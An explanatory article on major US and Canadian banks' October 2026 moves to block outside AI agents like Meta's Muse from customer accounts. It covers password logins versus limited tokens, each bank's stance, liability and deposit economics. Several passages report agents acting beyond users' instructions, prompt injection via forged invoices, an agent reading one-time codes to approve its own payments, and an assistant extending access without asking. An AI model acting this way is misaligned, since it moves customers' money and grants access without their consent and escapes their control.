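# Controlled access or a full ban: the 2026 dispute over AI agents in US bank accounts

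## How AI agents reach bank accounts and what the banks blocked

In October 2026, several of the largest US banks began blocking AI agents from their customers' accounts. An AI agent is software that uses a language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to choose and carry out actions for a person, such as opening a web page or making a payment. The banks' rules cover outside agents, which are run by the customer or by a company other than the bank. JPMorgan Chase announced its block on 13 October. Bank of America, Citi and the brokerage Charles Schwab adopted similar policies within a week, and Morgan Stanley and four big Canadian banks had joined them by the end of the month.

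The dispute is over what should happen next. A bank could keep outside agents out permanently, let customers use any agent they like, or offer controlled access (also called sanctioned access), in which an approved agent enters through a channel, and within limits, that the bank can enforce. Most of the US banks have done something narrower than a permanent ban, although much of the press coverage uses the word "ban" and so implies that they have already settled on one. What they did is easier to understand after seeing how an agent gets into an account.

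### Muse and what it does with a bank account

Muse, which Meta launched on 8 September 2026, is the agent mentioned most often in this dispute. Users give it errands such as sending emails, booking travel or keeping a calendar. *Is Muse Really the Answer to Meta's AI Woes?* (2026), from the payments news site PYMNTS, reports that Muse reached the top of Apple's App Store charts within days of its launch, even though some people inside Meta had worried about how it handles the sensitive data it needs.

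Personal finance was a large part of Muse's launch. *'You don't want rogue agents'*, a Fortune article (Hong, 2026), describes a Finances feature that lets users connect bank and investment accounts through Plaid, a data aggregator that links many apps to many banks. Muse can then use balances, transactions, investment holdings and mortgage details to give advice. For example, a user could ask whether they can afford a new car this year, and the answer would take account of their rent and credit card bill. As Plaid describes it, the feature does not move any money.

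*Canada's Big Banks to Block AI from Accessing Personal Bank Accounts* (Strickland, 2026), a report for the Newfoundland radio station VOCM, goes further and describes Muse as able to withdraw money, transfer funds and pay bills. Both descriptions can be right, because an agent that can operate a website can also reach an account without Plaid. Even if the bank offers outside agents no channel for paying bills, the agent can log in to the bank's website as the customer and pay them there.

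Amazon had already blocked Muse from its marketplace in September, saying the agent appeared to capture and store customers' login details, as PYMNTS reported in *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (2026). PayPal, Shopify, Stripe and Ticketmaster allowed the agent access.

### Logging in with the customer's password

Credential sharing means giving an app or agent one's bank username and password so that it can log in as the customer. The customer types them into the agent or saves them where the agent can use them. The agent opens the bank's ordinary website in a browser it controls and fills in the login form. If the bank texts a one-time code to the customer's phone, the customer passes it to the agent. The agent is then logged in to a normal banking session.

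Once an AI agent has logged in with the customer's credentials, it can read the balance and transactions from the bank's ordinary web pages. This is called screen scraping, and budgeting apps did it long before language models existed. Those apps ran scripts that programmers had written for particular pages. An agent built on a language model can navigate pages that nobody prepared it for, including those with buttons for adding a payee or sending a transfer.

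An agent that logs in with a customer's password can do everything the customer could do in that session, so a customer who only wants help with a budget also gives the agent the ability to empty the account. The agent's maker may have built in limits, but the bank can't enforce them. To revoke the access, the customer has to change the password.

When an agent logs in, the bank receives a correct password from what looks like a browser. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, the Axios report that brought the issue to wide attention, found that banks have trouble telling a human from an unauthorized bot. One bank executive told her that it was difficult to tell agents apart and to know whether the customer had authorized a given agent. Most banks' rules require people to log in to their own accounts, so an agent that uses the password breaks those rules even when the customer has agreed to everything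 it does. Mills later told CBS News, for *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026), that in many cases a customer had simply given a username or password to an agent that the bank had not vetted.

### Receiving a limited token through an API

The other way in uses an API, a dedicated interface through which one company's software requests data or actions from another's. The customer's permission usually travels by a standard called OAuth, and the steps look like this:

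1. In the agent's app, the customer picks their bank. The app, often by way of an aggregator such as Plaid, sends the customer to the bank's own sign-in page.
2. The customer signs in there, so the password goes only to the bank, and chooses which accounts to share.
3. The bank issues a token, a string of characters that stands for that permission.
4. The agent, or the aggregator on its behalf, attaches the token to each request it sends to the API. The bank's software checks the request against the permission and refuses anything outside it.
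5. The customer or the bank can revoke the token whenever they like. The password stays the same.

The Financial Data Exchange (FDX), an industry body, sets the technical standards for this kind of sharing in North America. The industry calls the arrangement open banking. Aggregators have long used passwords at institutions that offer no API, so an app that connects "through Plaid" usually, but not always, holds a token.

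A password gives an agent both read and write access, but with a token the bank can grant them separately. Read access lets the agent see account data, while write access lets it act, for example by sending a payment. If a token carries only read access, the API rejects a transfer request regardless of why the agent made it.

Write access can also be limited to certain actions. Hong gives the example of Scalable Capital, a German bank that opened its investment platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August 2026. Customers could use the assistants to analyze a portfolio, set up a savings plan or place a trade, but they had to approve the trades themselves. The assistants could not make payments or withdraw money.

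### The sequence of announcements

Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, said on the bank's third-quarter earnings call on 13 October that it was "not going to allow just any outside agent to come in" because of the risk to clients and to the bank. His wording leaves open the possibility that JPMorgan will admit some agents. PYMNTS took the rule to cover "unvetted" agents, and Albu (2026) writes in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that JPMorgan will keep outside agents out of its systems until it has finished building tools to protect customers.

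A JPMorgan spokesperson then told Hong more precisely that the bank blocks outside agents when it detects them trying to get into accounts by obtaining customers' credentials, but supports data sharing that customers have authorized through open banking providers. The block is therefore aimed at password logins. EconoTimes described this more carefully than most outlets did in its headline, *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

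Under that wording, the Plaid connection behind Muse's Finances feature should still work for JPMorgan customers. JPMorgan and Plaid ended a dispute in 2025 with a paid agreement on data access. Meta declined to tell Hong whether Muse could keep offering financial help if more banks tightened their rules.

Bank of America explained its position to CNBC on 14 October. According to Albu, the bank said it was limiting agents' access to consumer deposits while it worked out who is liable for a payment that an AI authorizes. It wanted a human to approve money leaving an account, and it was working with agent providers so that customers would not lose track of funds an agent had moved. PYMNTS, in *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026), adds that the bank is writing its liability rules with agent developers. Of all the October statements, this comes closest to a plan for controlled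 access, though it has no date. Keverenge (2026), in *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords*, reports that the bank took a firmer tone two weeks later in an email to customers, asking them not to share usernames or passwords with AI assistants and warning that they could be responsible for what follows.

The Financial Times had reported Citi's position by 19 October, according to Albu's summary of the report. Citi does not let outside agents or assistants log in to customer accounts or carry out transactions directly within its digital banking platforms. Customers can still grant certain open banking providers limited, read-only access to their account information.

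Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said in the same week that he gets a daily report on how many times the brokerage has had to block an agent, and that the number is "not many" (Dunya News, *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts*, 2026). PYMNTS reported on 19 October that Schwab was blocking Muse dozens of times a week, which is a small number for a firm with millions of clients. Wurster said Schwab blocks agents because it wants control over "authentication and the experience", which is a broader reason than security.

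On 22 October, Mills reported in Axios that major banks were detecting unauthorized agents inside customer accounts, and that some of those agents appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. EconoTimes noted that Reuters could not immediately verify the detections. Mills also reported that Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents from its platforms and that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were restricting them. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson told her that the bank had not observed rogue agents on its platforms, so its block seems to have been a precaution.

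It is unclear whether Wells Fargo blocks or restricts agents. Mills names it among the banks "racing to contain" the risks of agents but leaves it out of her list of banks that block or restrict them, and she quotes no one from the bank. Tom's Hardware retold the story the next day in *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* and went further than her report, including Wells Fargo among the banks that were blocking agents and changing their terms of service.

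RBC, Canada's largest bank, was the first in the country to act. On 27 October it sent all staff a memo announcing a block on Muse, citing unacceptable risk to clients. Its chief executive, Dave McKay, had said in a Bloomberg television interview the week before that the bank was considering a block. *加拿大最大银行对AI下封禁令* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, names Naim Kazmi, who heads technology and operations, and Erica Nielsen, who heads personal banking, as signatories of the memo.

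RBC confirmed the decision the next day. The block covers "direct access to authenticated RBC digital properties", including online banking, according to *Some Canadian banks blocking personal AI agents amid security concerns* (2026), a Canadian Press story published by BNN Bloomberg. RBC acknowledged that a small portion of its clients might be disappointed. BMO told the same reporter that AI agents may not access its digital services or carry out transactions there. *BMO, CIBC, RBC, TD Bank block personal AI agents* (Lagerquist, 2026) reported that CIBC and TD had taken the same position by 29 October. National Bank and Scotiabank, the other two of Canada's six big banks, had not answered the Canadian Press as of 28 October.

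### Bank by bank

The table shows each bank's position as of its October statements. "No statement" means the coverage attributes nothing to the bank on that point.

| Bank | Date (2026) | What it blocks | What stays open | On future access | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 13 October | Outside agents that log in with customers' credentials or act on accounts | Data sharing that the customer authorizes through open banking providers | Outside agents stay out until the bank's own protective tools are ready | Hong; Albu |
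| Bank of America | 14 October | Outside agents moving customers' money | Authorized connectors can read balances | Limits stay while it works out liability with agent developers; wants a human to approve money leaving | Albu; PYMNTS |
| Citi | By 19 October | Outside agents logging in or carrying out transactions | Read-only access for certain open banking providers | No statement | Albu |
| Charles Schwab | By 19 October | Unauthorized agents, Muse among them | Authorized connectors can read balances | No statement; wants control of authentication | PYMNTS; Dunya News |
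| Morgan Stanley | 22 October (Axios report) | Outside agents on its platforms | No statement | No statement | Mills |
| Wells Fargo | 22 October (Axios report) | No specific block on record | No statement | No statement | Mills |
| RBC | 27 October | Outside personal agents' direct access to online banking and other signed-in services | No statement | No commitment; its chief executive wrote that "trust will matter as much as capability" | BNN Bloomberg |
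| BMO | 28 October | AI agents accessing its digital properties or executing transactions | No statement | No statement | BNN Bloomberg |
| CIBC and TD | By 29 October | Personal agents' direct access to accounts and client information | No statement | No statement | Lagerquist |

### Why "blanket ban" is the wrong description

Citi is the clearest counterexample to the claim that banks imposed a blanket ban. Its customers cannot have an agent log in and pay a bill, but they can let certain open banking providers read their accounts. An agent that gets its data from one of those providers could then work with it, though a given agent's provider may not be on Citi's list. Muse's Finances feature depends on this kind of read access.

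JPMorgan, Bank of America and Schwab follow the same pattern, blocking write access but allowing read access through authorized connectors. Mills found that most banks have authorized read-only access or are moving towards it, much as they already do for budgeting software such as Quicken. Several executives told her that they need to find a middle ground because customers are going to want these agents. TechRadar, in the headline of *America's biggest banks are racing to stop AI agents from going rogue*, hoped that the banks would "stop short of a full ban". At the end of October, none of the four US firms that had explained their positions in any detail had imposed a full ban.

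The word "ban" fits better in Canada, where Global News ran the headline *AI agents banned by several of Canada's biggest banks as fears grow* (2026). BMO's statement, as reported, contains no exception. RBC's refers to "direct" access, which might leave room for an agent that gets its data through an intermediary, but RBC did not say so. The broader restrictions may be partly because Canadian banks have less of an alternative to offer. Kevin Andrews, a technology blogger, told Strickland in an interview that Canada is still "working towards" open banking. A US bank that refuses to let an agent use a password can direct the customer to a token instead, an option Canadian customers may have to wait for. Morgan Stanley's block could be just as broad, since its public comments don't address read-only access.

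JPMorgan's spokesperson described what the bank does "when we detect" an agent, but bank executives told Mills that agents are hard to detect. An agent that enters the right password and moves through the site at a human pace may escape detection. Schwab's daily count covers only the attempts it caught, and no bank has published an estimate of how many it missed.

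## The banks' case for keeping unapproved agents out

Mills reports that banks have blocked agents and started rewriting their terms of service because it is hard to tell a human from an unauthorized bot. The executives she spoke to called the situation horrifying. Dimon talked about "rogue agents", which could number in the thousands, according to Albu's account of the earnings call.

The word "rogue" is confusing because it could mean a thief's software, a customer's agent that has misunderstood its instructions, or an agent doing what the customer wanted but without the bank's approval. In most of the cases Mills describes, the customer had shared the login and agreed to the access. So the banks need a reason to refuse agents that their customers chose, and they have a fairly good one as long as those agents log in with passwords.

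### What the bank sees at login

When someone logs in, the bank's server receives a username, a password and perhaps a one-time code. It also receives indirect clues, such as the internet address of the connection, whether the browser holds a cookie from an earlier visit, and how fast the visitor types and clicks. Fraud software combines these clues to estimate how likely the visitor is to be the customer.

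Suppose a customer logs in from a laptop at home, and a thief who has tricked the customer out of the password and code logs in from a rented server. The bank can tell these two apart quite well using clues such as internet addresses and cookies. But the customer's agent could resemble either of them. If it runs on the customer's laptop, it has the same internet address and cookies as the customer. If it runs in its maker's data center, it connects from an unfamiliar machine, as the thief does. The clues help the bank work out which machine is connecting, but not whether the customer gave the agent permission, because that happened in a conversation the bank never saw.

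A task force of financial institutions, data aggregators and financial technology companies described the problem the same way in FDX's *Agentic AI, Open Finance, & Technical Standards* (2026), a brief published in April, six months before the blocks. The task force noted that most bot-detection systems were not designed to tell unauthorized automation from automation a customer has requested. In its example, a bank notices a surge of sessions that log in, open the transaction history and export the data in the same pattern. Some are customers' AI assistants and others are unauthorized scrapers. With no standard way to separate them, the bank risks blocking legitimate agents in order to prevent fraud. Some of the companies on the task force want more access to bank data, so their agreement is stronger evidence than the banks' own word.

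A bank that blocks every agent it detects doesn't have to guess whether the customer authorized it. But a thief has a strong reason to disguise an agent as a person, while the maker of a legitimate shopping or budgeting agent may not bother, so the block may be more likely to stop a legitimate agent than a thief's.

### What a password allows

An agent with a customer's password can do anything the customer can, even if its task only requires reading account information. The customer cannot attach conditions to the password, such as a maximum amount, a list of permitted payees or an end date.

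Banks' transfer limits apply to agents just as they do to customers, but are far too loose for most errands. If a bank caps transfers at $3,000 a day, an agent asked to pay a $90 phone bill could send $3,000 by mistake, and do it again the next day.

According to Mills, executives worry most about customers who have authorized an agent to buy things or move money. Speed adds to the risk, since an agent can repeat an action far more often than a person clicking through a website. Blocking agents from the website leaves other routes open. Mills reports that some banks have tracked agents contacting their call centers, where staff would have to work out who or what was calling.

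### Tracing a payment after it goes wrong

Suppose a customer asks an agent to pay the plumber. The agent searches the customer's email, finds a forged invoice and pays the account number printed on it. The bank's records show an ordinary transfer by a customer who logged in correctly. The customer's request and the forged invoice are in the agent's history, which is stored by the agent's maker or on the customer's computer.

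A customer who disputes an agent's payment will probably call the bank, since that is where the money was. Staff then have to decide whether the agent made a mistake, a criminal deceived it, or the customer approved the payment and now regrets it, but the bank's records look the same in all three cases.

Panelists at the November conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks, discussed how a bank could verify what a shopper had delegated to an AI agent. This is difficult because a bank may see what the agent spent but not what the shopper authorized, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026).

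This also weakens one of the banks' claims. Mills's sources told her that some agents appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. A bank that can't see those instructions can't be sure that an agent departed from them. The banks may be right in some cases, but they would need the customer's or the agent maker's records to show it.

A bank can hold the company behind an ordinary budgeting app to account. FDX's task force pointed out that when a customer runs a general-purpose agent, there may be no company to hold to account, and the customer may be the only party responsible for what the agent does. That makes the bank the obvious place for the customer to go for help. Mills reports that banks are already drawing up "day after" plans to quickly secure accounts or restore customers' access if something goes badly wrong.

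The banks' concern for customers has limits, though. *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026) reports that by late November, major US banks were warning customers that they could be financially responsible for an agent's errors. A bank can sincerely want to prevent such losses and also not want to pay for them. Who has to pay under Regulation E, the US rule on unauthorized electronic transfers, is a separate question.

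### A person to approve each payment

Bank of America's condition that a human should approve money leaving an account is the most specific safeguard any of the banks proposed in October. The customer could notice a wrong amount or an unfamiliar payee before the money left. Approval would also help against prompt injection, in which someone plants text in an email or web page that makes the agent follow their instructions instead of the customer's.

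Consumers seem to want something similar. PYMNTS found that people want an agent to ask permission before it completes a purchase, and only 35% of consumers in its survey data would let an agent access their saved payment credentials. These survey answers don't show what people do once they find an agent useful.

It is hard to decide how often to ask customers for approval. Taken literally, Bank of America's condition would require them to approve the monthly electricity bill as well as a transfer to a stranger. FDX's task force warned that repeated prompts cause "consent fatigue" and remove much of the benefit of delegating a task. A customer who has approved 30 routine payments in a month may not look closely at the next one. The condition would also slow down an agent that moves savings to a bank paying more interest, which would help the customer's current bank keep its deposits.

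### How regulators reacted

Banks had little federal guidance on agents to work from. In September, Pape (2026) wrote in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that the federal banking agencies had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, and that state attorneys general wanted Congress to move the opposite way. But regulators were becoming more worried about AI in general. On the day JPMorgan announced its block, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks, citing six people familiar with the matter.

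A person familiar with the discussions told the Financial Times that Wall Street executives had contacted the Federal Reserve about the rapid rise in customers using agents for financial transactions, Albu reports. The Fed declined to comment. Albu also reports that regulators privately welcomed the banks' restrictions, and that officials thought the law might need to be clearer about how a customer authorizes an autonomous system and who is liable when something goes wrong.

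Private approval has no legal force. It doesn't commit the Fed, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) or the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, to defending the blocks if a customer or an agent's maker challenges them.

Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr discussed AI agents in a speech on 16 November, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (Barr, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *Federal Reserve Governor Warns Agents Could Speed Up Bank Runs* (2026), he said major banks were reporting agents that tried to act inside customer accounts. The banks could not verify every agent's identity, whether it had the customer's permission, or whether it was following the customer's instructions. Barr was relaying the banks' reports, so his speech is not independent evidence of how common the problem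 is.

He recommended authentication, explicit consent for specific actions and technical limits on what agents can do. These are conditions for letting agents in, so his speech fits controlled access better than a permanent ban.

Barr also warned of a danger to the whole banking system. Agents could watch for differences in interest rates or signs of trouble at a bank and move deposits quickly. If many did so together, a bank run could develop within minutes, leaving banks and regulators little time to respond. Much of the coverage led with this warning, including EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), although Barr was giving his own views, not the Fed's. A few weeks earlier, Crosman (2026) had reported in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* that experts thought technical hurdles and depositors' inertia made it unlikely that Muse or another agent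 would sweep up everyone's deposits any time soon.

By December, regulators were reportedly also examining whether banks' liability policies for AI agents are unfair, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026). Regulators had welcomed the blocks, but a regulator can want unapproved agents kept out and still object to how a bank assigns the losses.

### Would the same arguments apply to an approved agent?

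Most of the banks' case concerns shared passwords and unlimited powers. Those objections would not apply to an agent whose maker the bank knows and which uses a limited token issued by the bank. Such a token might allow payments of up to $200 a week, only to payees the customer has already saved, and either the bank or the customer could revoke it at any time.

API credentials mostly remove the confusion at login. FDX's task force observed that when a bank has issued them to a known company, whoever presents them is either that company or a tool acting for it. The bank still has to make sure that a person granted the permission. A thief with the customer's password and one-time code could sign in and approve a token for their own agent. The task force also described an AI assistant that manages the connection between a separate finance app and the customer's bank. The assistant renews the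 app's access when it expires and later approves its request to see the customer's investment accounts, and three years pass without anyone asking the customer. A bank could prevent this by requiring a person to approve each renewal or extension.

The objection to unlimited powers no longer applies, because the bank's software would block a $3,000 transfer. But fixed limits can still miss some misuse. In another of the task force's examples, an agent with permission to read a checking account requests the full transaction history every five minutes instead of once a day. Each request is permitted, but the pattern looks like data harvesting.

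Tracing would remain the banks' strongest objection under controlled access. The bank would know which agent made a payment and which company to call, a large improvement on a password login. But the token records what the agent may do, not what the customer asked for on a particular day. If the agent pays $150 to the wrong saved payee, the payment looks valid to the bank. FDX's task force listed consent for each operation and non-repudiation (proof of who ordered an action, so that they can't later deny it) among the additional issues that arise when agents make payments through an API. Prompt injection also remains possible, although the cap limits how much an attacker could take.

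The need for human approval is no reason for a bank to refuse this agent, because the bank can make approval a condition of the token. Scalable Capital already requires its customers to approve trades that an AI assistant prepares. But the approval must come from the person. Bot Mutiny reports that in Reuters tests, Muse could retrieve text from the messaging app Signal through permissions on the user's device. An agent with similar access to text messages could read a bank's one-time code and approve its own payment, so a fingerprint check in the bank's app would be safer.

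Barr's worry about bank runs could apply equally to approved agents, since thousands of them could react to the same news at once. A $200 cap would make that harmless, but a cap high enough to let customers move their savings would not.

The banks mostly don't dispute that a limited, identified agent would be safer. Executives told Mills that they need a middle ground, but that for now the risks of being too permissive are too high. JPMorgan wants to wait for the protective tools it is building, and Bank of America wants to settle liability with agent developers first. These are reasonable grounds for a delay but much weaker grounds for a permanent ban. The banks' October statements, as reported, give no end date and don't list the conditions an agent would have to meet.

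A long delay also creates a security risk. FDX's task force warned that agents may go back to logging in with customers' passwords if they can't get the data they need through APIs.

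## The case for letting customers use their own agents

People often let someone else handle their money. A parent gives a daughter power of attorney, or a shop owner has a bookkeeper pay the suppliers. Opponents of the blocks see an AI agent as another such helper and think the customer should choose it. People disagree about whether US law already gives customers that right.

Customer choice could mean that a bank must admit any agent the customer sends, including one the customer built at home. It could also mean that agents must meet a safety standard and that the bank must admit whichever qualifying agent the customer chooses. The first version is hard to defend while agents log in with passwords, because a bank that had to admit every agent with the right password would also have to admit a thief's agent. Most of the arguments below support the second version at least as well as the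 first, and Meta's proposal is closer to the second.

### Who objects

Meta has an interest in the outcome, but it has not publicly demanded that banks admit every agent. When Hong asked about the blocks, the company pointed to the Personal Agent Protocol, or "Poppy", a standard it is developing with Sierra, an AI customer service company. The protocol covers how an agent identifies itself, gets the customer's permission and deals with a company on the customer's behalf. An agent that identifies itself is easy to block, so the protocol will help Muse's users only if banks admit agents that follow it.

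In 2025, JPMorgan planned to charge financial technology (fintech) companies for access to customer data. The Financial Technology Association, a trade group, wrote to President Trump that large banks were acting "to preserve their market position" and that Americans should control their own financial lives, according to Vixio's *US Banks, Fintechs Clash Over 'Exorbitant' Open Banking Access Fees*. FindKnowDo's *Trade Associations Clash Over Banks' Access Fees for Consumer Data* reports a warning that the fees would give banks control over AI assistants that could help people find better deals.

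Alex Rampell of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in fintech, wrote in *Big bank fees could kill competition* that the banks' aim was "strangling competition". He was more concerned about banks blocking apps they dislike than about the fees. Patrick McKenzie, who discloses that he advises the payments company Stripe, argued in Bits about Money's *Open Banking and payments competition* that the dispute over data was really about whether banks may monopolize payments. The October blocks fit his description fairly well, since most of the US banks that explained their rules let agents read accounts but not make payments. But all of these critics were writing about data fees, more than a year before the blocks.

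Consumer organizations have been more cautious. In May, the nonprofit FinRegLab (2026) launched a project on "personal financial agents", which it thinks could bring financial guidance to households with unstable finances or no affordable adviser. The heads of the Center for Responsible Lending and the National Foundation for Credit Counseling sit on its advisory board as individuals, alongside staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and JPMorgan. JPMorgan also helps fund the project. FinRegLab is trying to get these groups to agree on what agents should deliver and which safeguards they need, rather than campaigning for access.

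### The customer's money and the customer's decision

A bank deposit is a debt the bank owes the customer, who can normally ask for it back without giving a reason. An opinion piece in Payments Dive drew on this idea to object to data fees, because banks would charge Americans to move or invest "their own hard-earned money". The same reasoning applies to agents. Banks let customers make poor investments and overpay for insurance, so the risk that an agent will choose badly isn't enough to justify blocking it.

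The argument from customer choice supports letting an agent carry out a customer's plan, even a foolish one, but it doesn't extend to an agent that pays a criminal because of a forged invoice, since the customer never chose that payment. The argument therefore depends on having a record of what the customer chose, which banks complain they can't see.

The practical benefit is mostly closer attention, since an agent could check savings rates every day and few people check them even weekly. In *Who Does the Agent Work For?*, Hedges describes an example from the banking analyst Tom Brown. A customer tells an agent to get the best return on any cash above $10,000, keep the money federally insured and minimize fees. The agent then watches rates and moves the money whenever it is worthwhile, which Brown thought might be for a difference of five to ten basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).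 On $10,000 that is $5 to $10 a year, too little for most people to spend an evening on.

Hedges also expects agents to make it easier to leave a bank altogether. Someone who switches today has to redirect their salary and update the payment details for every bill. If an agent did that work, a bank with better rates or lower fees could win customers who stay with their bank because switching is a nuisance.

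A bank that decides which agents may access its accounts has a reason to exclude those that recommend competitors. Suppose two agents are equally safe, but one recommends the bank's own savings account and the other recommends whichever account pays the most interest. The bank would earn more by approving only the first, and outsiders would struggle to challenge the refusal if the bank kept its security assessment confidential.

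Amazon's decision to block Meta's Muse assistant in September has raised similar suspicions. Amazon has its own AI shopping assistant. It cited security, privacy and transparency after asking Meta to remove Amazon's site from Muse entirely. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, describes the block as part of a larger fight over who controls the customer relationship when agents do the buying.

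### Whose side is the agent on?

Hedges, a former chief data officer at Visa, rejects the assumption behind much of this case, arguing that "the AI agent does not work for the consumer". He thinks AI companies want to become the place where people ask about their finances, and to collect the data that comes with those questions. An agent the customer chose could, for instance, recommend a mortgage because the lender pays the agent's maker a commission, without the customer knowing that was the reason.

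Hedges has the same worry about agents that banks build. A bank's agent might push the bank's own products or try to raise its fee income, and customers would be right to distrust it. Conflicts of interest are a good reason for rules that apply to every agent, including the bank's. But because the bank has a conflict of its own, they do little to justify letting it choose which agents customers can use.

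*Call my agentic AI*, a commentary in Financial World, extends the principle to technology companies, arguing that all companies should let customers share their data with other providers. Under such a rule, Meta could ask a bank to open a customer's account to Muse, but the bank could also ask Meta for the data it holds on that customer, if the customer agreed. That would be fairer than requiring only banks to share data.

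### The $1.6 trillion estimate

The charge that banks are protecting cheap deposits owes much to Torsten Slok, chief economist at Apollo, an investment firm that competes with banks to make loans. He published Apollo's *Is an Agentic Bank Run Coming?* on 27 September, less than three weeks after Muse launched. He wrote that Muse and similar assistants could soon automatically move household cash from US checking accounts, which pay 0.1% on average, to accounts paying 3.3% to 5%. One of his examples was the online lender SoFi, which paid 4.5%, according to 金融界's *智能体银行挤兑"要来了？* (2026).

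Albu, drawing on the Financial Times, reports that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, equal to 16% of their liabilities, and that paying 3% on that money would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined annual earnings.

Three percent of $1.6 trillion is $48 billion, which is consistent with the $47 billion figure if the unrounded total is nearer $1.57 trillion. But banks deduct interest before tax, so if "earnings" in the comparison means profit after tax, the extra interest would reduce earnings by less than $47 billion. At the 21% federal rate, the reduction would be about $37 billion.

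The bigger assumption is that the banks end up paying 3% on every dollar. Businesses need some of this money for payroll, and households need some for rent and bills. Paying 3% on only a quarter of it would cost the banks about $12 billion. On the other hand, the $1.6 trillion leaves out interest-bearing savings accounts that pay far less than 3%, and agents could move that money too. The $47 billion is best read as the value of these deposits to the three banks, not as a forecast of what they will lose.

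In its base case, the consulting firm McKinsey estimates that agents put $65 billion of banks' net interest income on deposits at risk, as part of an estimate for global payments revenue. *AI agents are coming for your bank's easy money* (Mukherjee, 2026) cites that figure to argue that banks can no longer count on customer inertia. The $65 billion isn't much larger than the $47 billion for just three US banks, so McKinsey probably expects a much smaller share of deposits to move or reprice.

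### What a household with $10,000 would gain

At 0.1%, $10,000 in a checking account earns $10 a year. It would earn $330 at 3.3% or $500 at 5%, so moving all of it would gain the household $320 to $490 a year before tax.

Most households couldn't move all of it. If this one keeps $4,000 in checking for bills, the other $6,000 would earn an extra $192 to $294 a year. An agent could do somewhat better by moving more money out after payday and bringing it back before the rent is due. But if it brought the money back a day late and the bank charged a $35 overdraft fee, the fee would exceed a month's gain.

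The household could get most of this money without giving an agent write access, by opening a savings account and transferring the $6,000 once. An agent with read access, which most of the US blocks still allow, could point out the difference and recommend an account. The blocks stop agents from moving the money automatically, which matters mainly to people who would never make the transfer themselves. The size of banks' idle deposits suggests that there are many such people.

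People move idle cash when someone makes it easy, even without AI agents. McKinsey's *The end of inertia* gives the example of Yu'e Bao, a Chinese money-market fund that customers could use through a payment app. The fund had taken in $268 billion of idle cash by 2017. Raisin, a marketplace for savings accounts that operates mainly in Europe, has attracted more than $80 billion in deposits.

It is uncertain how soon agents will have a similar effect. A day after Crosman reported experts' doubts about a mass outflow, Vigna (2026) wrote in *Those sleepy deposits that are 90% of your customers are waking up* that Slok might be premature, but "not that premature". Early adopters, at least, are interested in the tools. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026) found that 37% of AI "power users" rely on AI as their main tool for managing money.

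### What would happen to bank lending

Slok was more concerned about loans than about bank profits. Banks use cheap deposits to fund lending, and he warned that if every household used an agent to get the best return on its cash, banks could lose much of that funding, which would be a problem for the whole financial system.

The danger is easy to overstate, because money that leaves one bank usually goes to another. If an agent moves $6,000 from JPMorgan to SoFi, SoFi has $6,000 more to lend. Beliūnas (2026) argues in *The Agentic Bank Run is coming for banking's cheapest money* that most of the cash would never leave the banking system and that agents threaten banks' profits long before they threaten deposits. Even when a household buys into a money-market fund and the fund buys government debt, the seller of that debt normally ends up with a bank deposit.

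But deposits would cost banks more, and customers could move them more quickly. Suppose a small bank has $100 million in loans, makes a profit of $1 million a year, and pays 0.1% on $30 million of its deposits. If competition from agents forced it to pay 4% on those deposits, its costs would rise by $1.17 million a year, more than its whole profit. To recover that from borrowers, it would have to charge about 1.2 percentage points more on every loan. It could also close branches, add account fees or lend less.

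Hedges thinks community banks are especially vulnerable for this reason. Their margins depend more on cheap deposits, and they may lack the systems that larger banks use to offer different rates to different customers. So a policy that makes the biggest banks compete harder for deposits could hurt community banks the most.

A supporter of customer choice can accept all of this and still object to the blocks. The extra $1.17 million goes to the small bank's depositors, who had been subsidizing its loans, mostly without realizing it. They were always free to move their money. A bank that blocks agents to preserve its funding is relying on customers not to notice a better offer, and a regulator has little reason to protect that.

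Banks have faced a similar threat before. In the 1970s, when federal rules capped the interest banks could pay, the brokerage Merrill Lynch offered an account that paid market rates. Hedges writes that the account drew more than $200 billion in low-cost deposits from banks within five years. In 1982 Congress let banks offer market-rate accounts too, which reduced the threat. No such cap stops banks from raising their rates today. Albu reports that a senior partner at the consulting firm Simon-Kucher suggested banks could also give customers reasons to stay, such as loyalty programs linked to the rates they pay on loans.

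A sudden outflow is more serious than a gradual one, because a bank can't call in its mortgages over a weekend. That could justify limits on how much money agents can move at once, but not stopping an agent from moving one household's $6,000.

### Are the banks protecting their deposits?

The banks have publicly given security and liability as their reasons for the restrictions. Albu reports that US lenders were also telling regulators at the time that agents could move idle deposits into higher-yielding products. International Business Times' *Banks are closing the door to AI agents* (2026) describes the limits as part of a wider contest over deposits, in which banks also face rewards on stablecoins (digital tokens that track the dollar) and crypto firms seeking bank charters.

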